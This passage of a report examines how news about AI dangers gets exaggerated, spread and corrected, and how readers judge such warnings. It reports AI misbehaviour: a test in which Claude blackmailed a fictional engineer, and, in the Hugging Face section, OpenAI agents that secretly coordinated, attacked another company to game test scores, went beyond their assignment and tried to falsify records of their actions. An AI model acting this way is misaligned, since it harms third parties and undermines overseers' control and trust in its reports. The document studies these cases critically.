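| Ransomware statistic, 2025: working paper | AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks | AI powers 80% of ransomware, or of all malware | Outside security researchers, after which MIT withdrew the paper | Nearly seven months |
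| PromptLock, 2025: ESET's announcement | The first known AI-powered ransomware, not yet seen in attacks | Real malware, in the view of some analysts | The New York University team that built it, then ESET | About a week |
| Blackmail test, 2025: Anthropic's system card | Claude blackmailed an invented engineer in 84% of runs | Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair | Nobody, though some articles explained the test further down | No correction |
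| Spying campaign, 2025: Anthropic's report and summary | AI did 80 to 90% of the campaign | The same, or "fully AI-orchestrated" attacks | Anthropic, which changed the request rate but not the percentage | One day for the request rate |
| Claude Mythos, 2026: Anthropic's announcement | AI can beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release | Nobody, though outside tests supported part of the original claim | No correction |
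| Extinction warnings, 2026: posts by Coxon and Hubinger | AI's developers believe it could wipe out humanity by 2030 (Coxon); the chance is over 10% within ten years (Hubinger) | Over 10% this decade | Nobody can yet | Still open |

### Between the source and the headline

The most common change was to leave out a caveat. Headlines didn't mention that the model in the blackmail test lacked alternatives, or that OpenAI had doubts about its own decision on GPT-2.

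Leaving out the word "simulation" or "test" does more damage, because readers mistake a test for a real event. Some posts about the drone left it out, as did headlines about the blackmailed engineer. With the ransomware statistic, a label applied to eight gangs was repeated as if it were a fact about each of their attacks.

Some accounts also presented possibilities as things that had happened. The colonel described his thought experiment as if it had taken place, and the ransomware paper treated a forecast about one gang as evidence.

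All of these changes can happen without anyone lying. Someone shortening a sentence to fit a headline will usually cut the qualification, because the sentence still makes sense without it and sounds more surprising.

The exaggeration was often already in the original source. Reporters who accurately repeated the drone simulation, the ransomware percentage or the inflated request rate in the spying story still misinformed readers. The sources for the Facebook, GPT-2 and blackmail stories were fairly careful, and the exaggeration came later. PromptLock falls in between, because ESET's caveat came only after its opening claim.

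These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often each step fails. Larger studies can measure that, but the best of them cover health news or social media in general, not AI.

### Exaggeration in press releases

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers they described and with 668 news stories. They looked for advice that went further than the paper's, causal claims based only on a correlation, and conclusions about people based on studies of animals or cells. They graded the wording of each text, ranking "wine might increase cancer risk" above "wine is associated with cancer" and below "wine increases cancer risk". They counted a press release or news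 story as exaggerated if its wording ranked above the paper's.

Each kind of exaggeration appeared in 33% to 40% of the press releases. Two later studies used almost the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from journals such as the Lancet and Nature. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 newer releases from the same universities as the first study.

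| Study | Kind of claim | News exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News exaggerated after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, 2014 | Advice | 58% | 17% |
| | Cause | 81% | 18% |
| | Animals or cells to people | 86% | 10% |
| Sumner and colleagues, 2016 | Advice | 46% | 25% |
| | Cause | 80% | 26% |
| Bratton and colleagues, 2019 | Advice | 49% | 60% |
| | Cause | 82% | 16% |
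| | Animals or cells to people | 72% | 9% |

A press release counts as "accurate" here if it claimed no more than the paper did, even if the paper itself exaggerated. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites an analysis of the 50 health studies shared most online, which found that 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles overstated the evidence for cause and effect.

The results for causal claims are stable. Multiplying the 2014 rates by the numbers of stories suggests that about seven in ten stories with an inflated causal claim followed a press release that had already inflated it. Journalists or their editors added the exaggeration in the rest.

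The result for advice disappeared in the newest study, perhaps because advice is hard to grade. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, for example, a press officer may sensibly add that readers shouldn't eat too much of it. Bratton and colleagues had to count such advice as exaggeration because it was not in the paper.

Press officers might exaggerate to get more coverage, but there is little evidence that this works. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with inflated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two later British studies found no clear advantage either. However, a Dutch study discussed by Bratton and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

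All these studies examined press releases as press offices wrote them, but Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial. Nine press offices sent them 312 releases before publication, and the researchers suggested more careful wording for a random selection. Headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 56% of news stories based on releases that received suggestions about causal wording, and in 52% of stories based on the rest. In both groups, 55% of releases received coverage.

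The improvement is small, but the press releases also changed little. Many were already carefully worded, and press offices accepted the change in only 35 of the 59 releases whose main claim needed one. The trial is stronger evidence that careful wording doesn't reduce coverage than that it greatly improves the news.

Press offices seemed to become more careful. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after an earlier study of health news had received wide publicity. The fall may have had other causes, and the corresponding fall in news stories was too small to distinguish from chance.

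Caveats can also carry over from press releases to news stories. In Sumner and colleagues' combined university and journal samples, only about 15% of releases contained a caveat, but news stories were far more likely to include one if the release did. The headline may still omit it, as in the blackmail coverage. Adams and colleagues point out that a journalist normally writes the story and a sub-editor writes the headline, so the headline writer is one step further from the source.

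These studies would be harder to repeat for AI. A health researcher's press release usually accompanies a peer-reviewed paper, so outsiders can compare the two. Anthropic wrote both the full report and the summary of the spying campaign, and outsiders had no independent account of the evidence.

### What AI news covers

Research on AI news shows that journalists depend heavily on companies. Besides the British figures on industry sources, Nielsen describes a Canadian study which found that established media included few critical voices and covered AI more like business news than science news. A review of 30 studies likewise found that coverage was mostly positive about AI and took an economic angle.

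Some journalists would like to be more critical but find it difficult. *From Hype to Reality*, Fermiano and Goerg's study for the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries in 2024 and interviewed 12 specialists. The obstacles included secretive companies, economic pressure, technical complexity and too little access to independent experts. The journalists had volunteered, and half had already written about AI, so the average newsroom may know even less about the subject.

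The most useful study of stories about AI dangers is Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 12,385 articles that described harm and to sort the harms into seven categories. On a sample of 300 harms, the model's sorting mostly matched the researchers' own. The table shows the percentage of articles that mentioned each of three categories.

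| Outlets | Social, economic and environmental harm | Misuse by people | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United States, left-wing outlets | 36.7 | 36.2 | 24.9 |
| United States, right-wing outlets | 25.7 | 43.1 | 36.1 |

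The gap between left and right in the United States is about as wide as many gaps between countries. Some of it reflects different ideas of what counts as harm. Right-wing outlets wrote about governments misusing AI to promote left-wing views, while left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right propaganda.

Failures of AI systems themselves, the subject of most of the cases in the first table, appeared in only about a fifth of American articles. This coverage again differed by politics, with left-wing outlets writing about chatbots with weak safeguards and right-wing outlets about machines that might wipe out humanity. Yet between 2023 and 2026, concern about extinction rose among American liberals but not among conservatives, so what readers' favourite outlets emphasise may not reliably predict what those readers will later fear.

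Allaham and colleagues could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, and the figures for right-wing outlets come from only about 460 articles. The study measured which dangers outlets wrote about, not whether they described them accurately, so it can't show that one country's press exaggerates more than another's.

Coverage of everyday uses of AI is much more positive. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and social media posts about language models in health. The tone was generally positive and became more so between late 2022 and late 2024. When people mentioned risks, they mostly meant inaccurate information, and they rarely explained that a model generates new text rather than looking up an answer. TikTok videos and Reddit posts were less likely than professional articles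 to mention risks. Someone who follows AI mainly through such posts may read a story about blackmail or extinction without knowing much about the ordinary ways these systems fail.

### Clicks and shares

Editors have a financial reason to prefer negative headlines, though it is weaker than the saying "if it bleeds, it leads" suggests. The website Upworthy used to show visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story and count the clicks. The main analysis in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) covered 12,448 of these experiments, run from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

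The 2.3% is a relative increase. Visitors clicked on about 1.39% of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word would bring roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. That difference is too small for a single reader to notice, but it could matter to a large website.

Among negative words, those expressing sadness attracted clicks, those expressing anger made no clear difference, and those expressing fear slightly reduced clicks, although the researchers had predicted an increase. This counts against the idea that news sites frighten people about AI because fear attracts readers. However, Upworthy advertised itself as a source of positive news, so its readers may have been unusually reluctant to click on something frightening. The researchers also suggest that people may publicly share alarming stories that they would not choose to read in private.

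The best-known study of sharing is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). It traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all about claims that fact-checkers had examined. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread true and false news equally, so they did not explain the gap.

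Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was part of the reason. They compared the topics of each rumour with tweets that a sample of users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours resembled those tweets less than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise. The researchers did not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

However, a later analysis, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), concludes that true and false news probably spread in much the same way and differ mainly in how "infectious" they are, meaning how readily each person passes them on. Even this difference does not appear everywhere. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers in the Diffusion of Vaccine Misinformation* examined a Taiwanese forum and found that true and false posts had almost the same average number of reposts, 2.39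 and 2.33.

A story about a drone turning on its operator is more novel than a report that the air force ran no such test, so the Twitter findings fit that story well. But they don't show that false AI stories generally spread faster than true ones, because Vosoughi and colleagues had no separate category for AI and studied only claims that someone had chosen to check. Some true AI stories, such as the one about Mythos 5's fake accounts, are also highly novel, which gives them the same advantage as an invented story.

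### How far corrections travel

Corrections usually arrive after most of the sharing is over. X, formerly Twitter, lets users write a note that appears under a misleading post if enough people with different views find it helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes, of which 6,757 had a note appear. They estimated what would have happened to those posts without the note by combining the histories of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

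Over the next two days, a note reduced further reposts by 46% but total reposts by only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of reposts would have happened before the note appeared. The colonel's correction came one day after the main headlines, which is quick for a newsroom but slow for social media.

Corrections also attract less interest. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of the 2017 French presidential election, found that false stories were shared an average of 27 times each, and articles debunking them seven times. The researchers may have missed some debunking articles, since their list came from a single newspaper, Le Monde.

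People who do see a correction generally believe it, at least in part. For years many researchers and journalists thought corrections often backfired and made people cling to their mistakes. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated an early finding of this effect, and that corrections typically make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

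The wording and source of a correction seem to matter a great deal. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed with a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Each participant then saw CBC retract the story, an outsider question it, both, or neither.

Without a correction, 63% believed the story. An outsider's doubts lowered this to 53%, and CBC's retraction lowered it to 19%. Seeing both messages reduced belief less than seeing the retraction alone. CBC openly admitted the error while the outsider only asked questions, so the retraction's clarity may explain its larger effect as much as its source does. Either way, a vague note like MIT's on the ransomware paper is a weak correction, even from the right institution.

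Trust in CBC fell slightly when it admitted its mistake, by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found a similar trade-off in Chile, where political fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the news. An editor who expects few readers to notice a mistake therefore has some reason to stay quiet. Both experiments were about political or general news, and neither tested a correction to a story about AI.

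### Checks in the newsroom

There is less evidence about what newsrooms do to check AI claims before publication. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network supports reporters who investigate AI. Fermiano and Goerg carried out their study partly to guide that programme, but did not design it to test whether such support makes stories more accurate. Two weeks after Coxon's posts, the columnist Linehan wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that media coverage still left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

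Most of the checks that exposed the false stories were easy, such as phoning a few specialists or reading the sources in the footnotes, but in each case people made them only after the story had spread.

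## Why readers doubt or mock warnings about AI

Few readers can ask a specialist about a story on AI or check a paper's sources, so they judge the story by things like who gives the warning, what that person sells and whether it reminds them of a film. These clues often justify some doubt, but they rarely show that a danger is invented.

### Warnings from companies that sell AI

Lee Vinsel's 2021 essay on criti-hype focused more on critics than on companies. Horning notes in *The postman always rings twice* that such critics can end up promoting the technology they condemn.

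*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers promise, gives the example of software that supposedly reads people's emotions. If campaigners win a ban on its use at protests, employers can still use it on job applicants, and the ban suggests that the software works. Such a law addresses "wishful worries" about an imaginary product but does little about the "actual agonies" the real one causes.

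The charge of criti-hype depends on the claim about the product being false. A critic who repeats a true claim about what an AI system can do isn't hyping it, even if the company is pleased. Whether a warning about AI hackers is criti-hype therefore depends on how well AI can hack. By December 2026, the British and American governments had both reported attacks that AI agents largely carried out.

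Many people suspect that AI companies frighten the public on purpose. Vice introduced its interview with Vinsel by saying that people tell you about ruin "when they're selling something". In September 2026, about a quarter of Americans thought the extinction warnings were marketing.

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the best recent version of the argument, without accusing anybody of lying. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and that the warnings may help to sell AI without anyone intending it. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share sales. Companies worth that much need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and a technology that could end civilization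 sounds that powerful.

A technology can be powerful without being useful to customers. They want a product that is reliable and safe, and a warning of extinction suggests neither. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March 2026, says frightening talk may put off consumers but attract investors, because it implies that only a few companies can build the technology safely. Dario Amodei had argued that careful companies should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do, and in February Anthropic raised $30 billion. But investors could also look at Anthropic's products and sales, so the timing is weak evidence that frightening talk attracted the investment.

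Warnings also invite regulation, which companies usually try to avoid. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the reply comes from one side of the dispute, but the historical comparison is fair. Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current in the 1880s is a better example of warning for profit, because he had invested in direct current and was warning about a rival's product. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of something similar when he said it wanted governments to restrict freely available models.

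Political spending in 2026 shows how divided the industry was. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to a network of campaign groups opposed to most AI regulation, and that two prominent investors gave $25 million each. The Brockmans' donation would be odd if the industry had agreed on a strategy of frightening the public, because frightened voters might demand the laws that the donation was meant to prevent.

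However, some companies may want regulation. Techdirt quotes a report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the White House would accept arguments from Anthropic and OpenAI for tighter restrictions, which might make those two companies' lead permanent. A rule that costs every developer the same amount hurts small competitors most. The network Brockman supports also makes this argument, although his own company would likely benefit from such a rule.

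Some people find it suspicious that Elon Musk and others warn about AI while building it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that commercial pressures make the race to build AI hard to stop, so a person can fear it and still take part. This makes their behaviour understandable, but the same reasoning would excuse almost anyone who joined the race.

The profit argument is much weaker against people who don't sell AI. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction alongside the heads of AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. An academic may win grants with an alarming theory, and someone who resigns may enjoy the attention, but neither earns money when a company sells more AI.

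### Earlier warnings that came to nothing

People who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf sometimes mean that every new technology provokes a panic. At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

The history doesn't support her very well. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and shaking of trains could drive passengers mad, and newspapers ran alarming stories about violent "railway madmen". The doctors were wrong, but they weren't predicting human extinction. Early fears of electricity were more sensible. In 1889 John Feeks, a New York lineman, died in a tangle of overhead wires, and residents demanded that the companies bury the wires.

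The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, provoked predictions that the world would end. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already examined the idea and were almost unanimous that the machine was safe. AI researchers have not reached similar agreement about the risks of AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun, two of the field's leading figures, disagree so sharply about these risks that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

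The millennium bug is the hardest of these cases to interpret. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Programmers spent years repairing the software, governments spent billions, and very little went wrong. Many people remember the warning as a false alarm, although the repairs may have prevented the failures. Because people acted on the warning, the case is a poor precedent for ignoring other warnings.

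Vinsel argues more broadly in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* that early stories about a new technology are almost always wrong, because nobody can foresee how people will use it. This is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios of AI's future, whether they end with AI destroying humanity or with everything turning out well.

Others say, more narrowly, that people who work on AI safety have already raised false alarms about particular AI systems. Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist who chaired Guo's panel, said that people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. But the best-known warnings didn't predict anything that those releases could disprove. Neither the 2023 letter calling for a pause nor the Center for AI Safety's statement gave a date for a disaster.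 In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within five to 20 years, so his forecast could still come true as late as 2043. OpenAI's concern about GPT-2, which critics also like to cite as a false alarm, was that people would use it to produce spam and fake news.

Some advocates have made the charge of exaggeration easier to believe. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, which it thought could threaten humanity's existence if they went badly wrong. Meta had already released a model above that limit, Llama 2, and no catastrophe followed. The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction of disaster, but a reader who remembers it and sees how harmless Llama 2 now looks has some reason to think the Future Society set its limit too low.

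Warnings without dates have the opposite problem. They can't fail, so the public never learns which forecasters deserve to be believed.

### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

Discounting warnings is sometimes rational. Suppose a reader thinks that 5% of the possible dangers people discuss are real, and that 90% of the real ones prompt a warning. The more often harmless ones also prompt warnings, the less a warning should worry the reader.

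| Out of 1,000 possible dangers | 10% of harmless cases draw a warning | 50% of harmless cases draw a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 50 real dangers | 45 | 45 |
| Warnings about the 950 harmless cases | 95 | 475 |
| Share of warnings that are about a real danger | 45 of 140, or 32% | 45 of 520, or 9% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The warnings about real dangers are the same in both columns, but the additional false alarms lower the reader's belief from 32% to 9%. A person who has heard many false alarms can therefore reasonably react much less to the next warning.

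Even in the second column, the warning raises the reader's belief from 5% to 9%. A 9% chance of serious harm would justify many precautions, since people insure their houses against losses that are much less likely.

The example also shows that the profit argument, "They would say that anyway," can justify ignoring a warning but not feeling safer because of it. If a company would warn about 90% of harmless products as well as 90% of dangerous ones, its warning provides no information about the danger, and the reader's estimate should stay at 5%. A lower estimate would be justified only if the company were more likely to warn about harmless products than dangerous ones.

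The model treats everyone who gives warnings as a single source, which is an important flaw. Suppose one researcher has the record in the first column and another has the record in the second, and both examine the same thousand cases. A reader who can't tell them apart should give any warning from the pair about a 14% chance of being right. That is too low for the careful researcher's warnings and too high for the careless one's. People make this mistake when they lump together a colonel's anecdote, a ransomware statistic and a test by the UK AI Security Institute as "AI scare stories".

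Warnings from several people can also be stronger evidence than a warning from one. If a second careful researcher independently gives the same warning, the 32% rises to 81%, but it stays at 32% if the second has only read the first one's report. Coxon and the colleagues who supported him had worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

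Nobody can fill in such a table for human extinction, because there are no past cases to count.

### Attention to present harms

Other critics object that warnings of extinction leave out the harms AI already causes. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, lists harms that AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. Hanna and Bender argue that corporate labs use talk of existential risk to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

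Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, applies the argument to a Time article about a report commissioned by the US government. The report recommended limits on the computing power used to train models, and possible jail terms for people who published the inner workings of powerful ones. Bender objected that it treated the models themselves as the danger. She thought it should have looked at companies that take artists' work without paying and at the workers who have to sanitize what the models produce. In her view, people who fear AI and people who promote it discuss the technology among themselves and leave out those it already harms.

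Her point about whose problems get attention is serious and doesn't depend on what AI will be able to do. Later events have weakened some of the supporting argument, though. Hanna and Bender compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", toys that give random answers to questions, and called the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems without being told to.

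Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument step by step so that they could test it. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

They found little evidence for most of this. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

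This is decent evidence that lawmakers had not forgotten present harms, but it doesn't show how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Experimenters have since approached that question by showing people different news stories. The evidence also predates Coxon's posts, which reached a far larger audience than the warnings Swoboda and colleagues studied. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data could help people now but might do nothing to prevent a takeover by a future system.

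### Stories that sound like films

Warnings of extinction by machine are easy to laugh at because they resemble a familiar film plot. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that fiction fundamentally shapes what people expect of AI, and that this contributes to exaggerated fears of armed machines that wipe out humanity. This influence shows in the drone story, which the Royal Aeronautical Society published under a heading about Skynet. But the source of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, just as films about pandemics don't make pandemics less likely.

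Some people who mock warnings about AI also argue against them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Others have pointed out that even a very intelligent machine would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated.

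Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it would probably get around such obstacles. That follows from the definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a system. Their reply to Pinker is more convincing. He advises against building the dangerous machine, and people who want to pause AI development propose the same thing, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely companies are to follow that advice. By 2023, Schmidt had become more worried, mainly about people misusing AI.

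Many sceptics also think the real danger comes from careless or malicious people, rather than from AI itself as in the films. Most Americans seem to agree, judging by Quinnipiac University's September poll. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human error would prevent many disasters, but see no reason to study only one kind of danger.

Ridicule is harder to answer than a request for evidence. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes a critic who described efforts to make AI beneficial as a "comic book super-villain level plot" by America's financial elite. The paper dismisses such remarks as attacks on character. A doubter who asks for evidence can change their mind when it arrives, but someone who jokes about the Terminator hasn't asked for any and may look foolish if they later take the subject seriously. Ridicule might also discourage researchers from reporting something strange before they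 are certain of it, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 would have seemed far-fetched in a film. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

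OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of their attempts to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that some joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They also tried to falsify records of what they had done.

Outsiders could examine this incident far better than the spying campaign Anthropic reported. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But they relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and called those tools "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR said that, except where noted, nothing else important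 to the conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August. The headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also promised to tell readers what the company still hadn't disclosed.

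One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. The first claim is easier to defend than the second, because the incident shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate to break rules when nobody has asked them to. But the agents were after a test score, and the incident gives no evidence of when a more dangerous one might follow or whether other warnings will come first.

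### Testing the warnings on voters

In a study by Engagious, an American consultancy that refines messages for businesses and campaigners, the break-in also changed how people responded to warnings. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

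The first script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. YouGov's polling on AI and the end of humanity showed a similar political divide.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that this one real example made catastrophic risk seem plausible to participants, and that future dangers no longer seemed like "implausible cases of fearmongering".

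Participants in the second round mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. These participants were more willing to believe a danger that reminded them of a film. But the new script had mentioned Hollywood and science fiction, so Engagious can't tell how many of them would have thought of films on their own.

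The study is useful but weak evidence. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work, which matters because its stated purpose was to find a persuasive case for regulation. It also changed several parts of the script between rounds, including replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. No group heard the new script without the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from including it. Participants may also have taken one serious incident as stronger evidence of catastrophe than it was.

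Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the break-in, and mentioning future catastrophe last. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, also favours near-term harms over extinction. Campaigners who follow this advice will talk more about present harms, which is roughly what Hanna and Bender wanted, though for a different reason.

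In the first round, participants backed all six regulatory measures that Engagious described, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared a future disaster. When Engagious played them an optimistic script from the other side, many also did not believe its promises of longer lives, cheaper food or an "infinitely patient tutor" for every child.

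## Whether exaggerated stories lower trust in AI research

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether AI hype damages trust in researchers, and studies of related questions have had mixed results. People who complain about the hype often assume that it does, which is plausible, since most people trust someone less after catching them exaggerating.

### What would test the claim

The claim is that an exaggerated story about an AI danger leaves readers trusting AI researchers less than an accurate story about the same finding would. Comparing people who read the exaggerated story with people who read no story would not test this, because an accurate story about a frightening result might lower trust too.

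An experiment could use the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 to measure whether exaggerated stories lower trust. Several thousand people would first rate how competent and honest they think AI researchers are. Each person would then read one of three articles, assigned at random: an accurate account of the test, a version that leaves out that the engineer was fictional, or an article about gardening. Half of those who read the exaggerated version would later learn how the test really worked. Everyone would rate the researchers again immediately and a month later, and would then say whether they believed a new, well-supported warning.

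Exaggeration might raise trust before the correction, because readers who believe the story may think the researchers have discovered something important. Any loss of trust would then come when readers learn that the story was exaggerated, and many never do. Those who do might blame the journalist instead of the researchers, so the experiment should ask about both.

The experiment would need many participants, because any loss of trust may be as small as CBC's was when it retracted a false story. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, requires about 1,600 people in each group.

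No published study appears to have done all this. *The hype effect*, the experiment with video segments, came closest and found little direct effect, but its viewers did not later learn that a segment had misled them.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel to rate scientists on 13 points, each from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average ratings from February 2025, when 1,716 people took part. Higher ratings are more favourable.

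| Point rated | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Benefit to the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Catching mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Not cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |

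Walter and colleagues attribute the negative view of AI scientists mainly to unintended consequences. AI scientists did score lowest on that measure, but the gap between them and other scientists was slightly wider on trustworthiness. People rated AI scientists nearly as well as other scientists at catching mistakes and not cutting corners. People seem to have more doubts about whose interests AI scientists serve than about how carefully they work.

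It is hard to tell how much the news contributed to this. In March 2023, the panel reported which media they used. Those habits and political ideology together explained 16.5% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2024. In 2025, they explained 6.7%, compared with 37.7% for scientists in general. Ideology alone explained about 2% of the variation for AI scientists in 2025, which leaves roughly five percentage points for media habits.

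This counts against the idea that a few sensational outlets have turned their audiences against AI scientists. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of exaggerated stories that appear everywhere. If Fox News and the BBC both report that a drone killed its operator, comparing their audiences won't show how the story affected either one. The survey also recorded which outlets people followed, not which stories they read, and Walter and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

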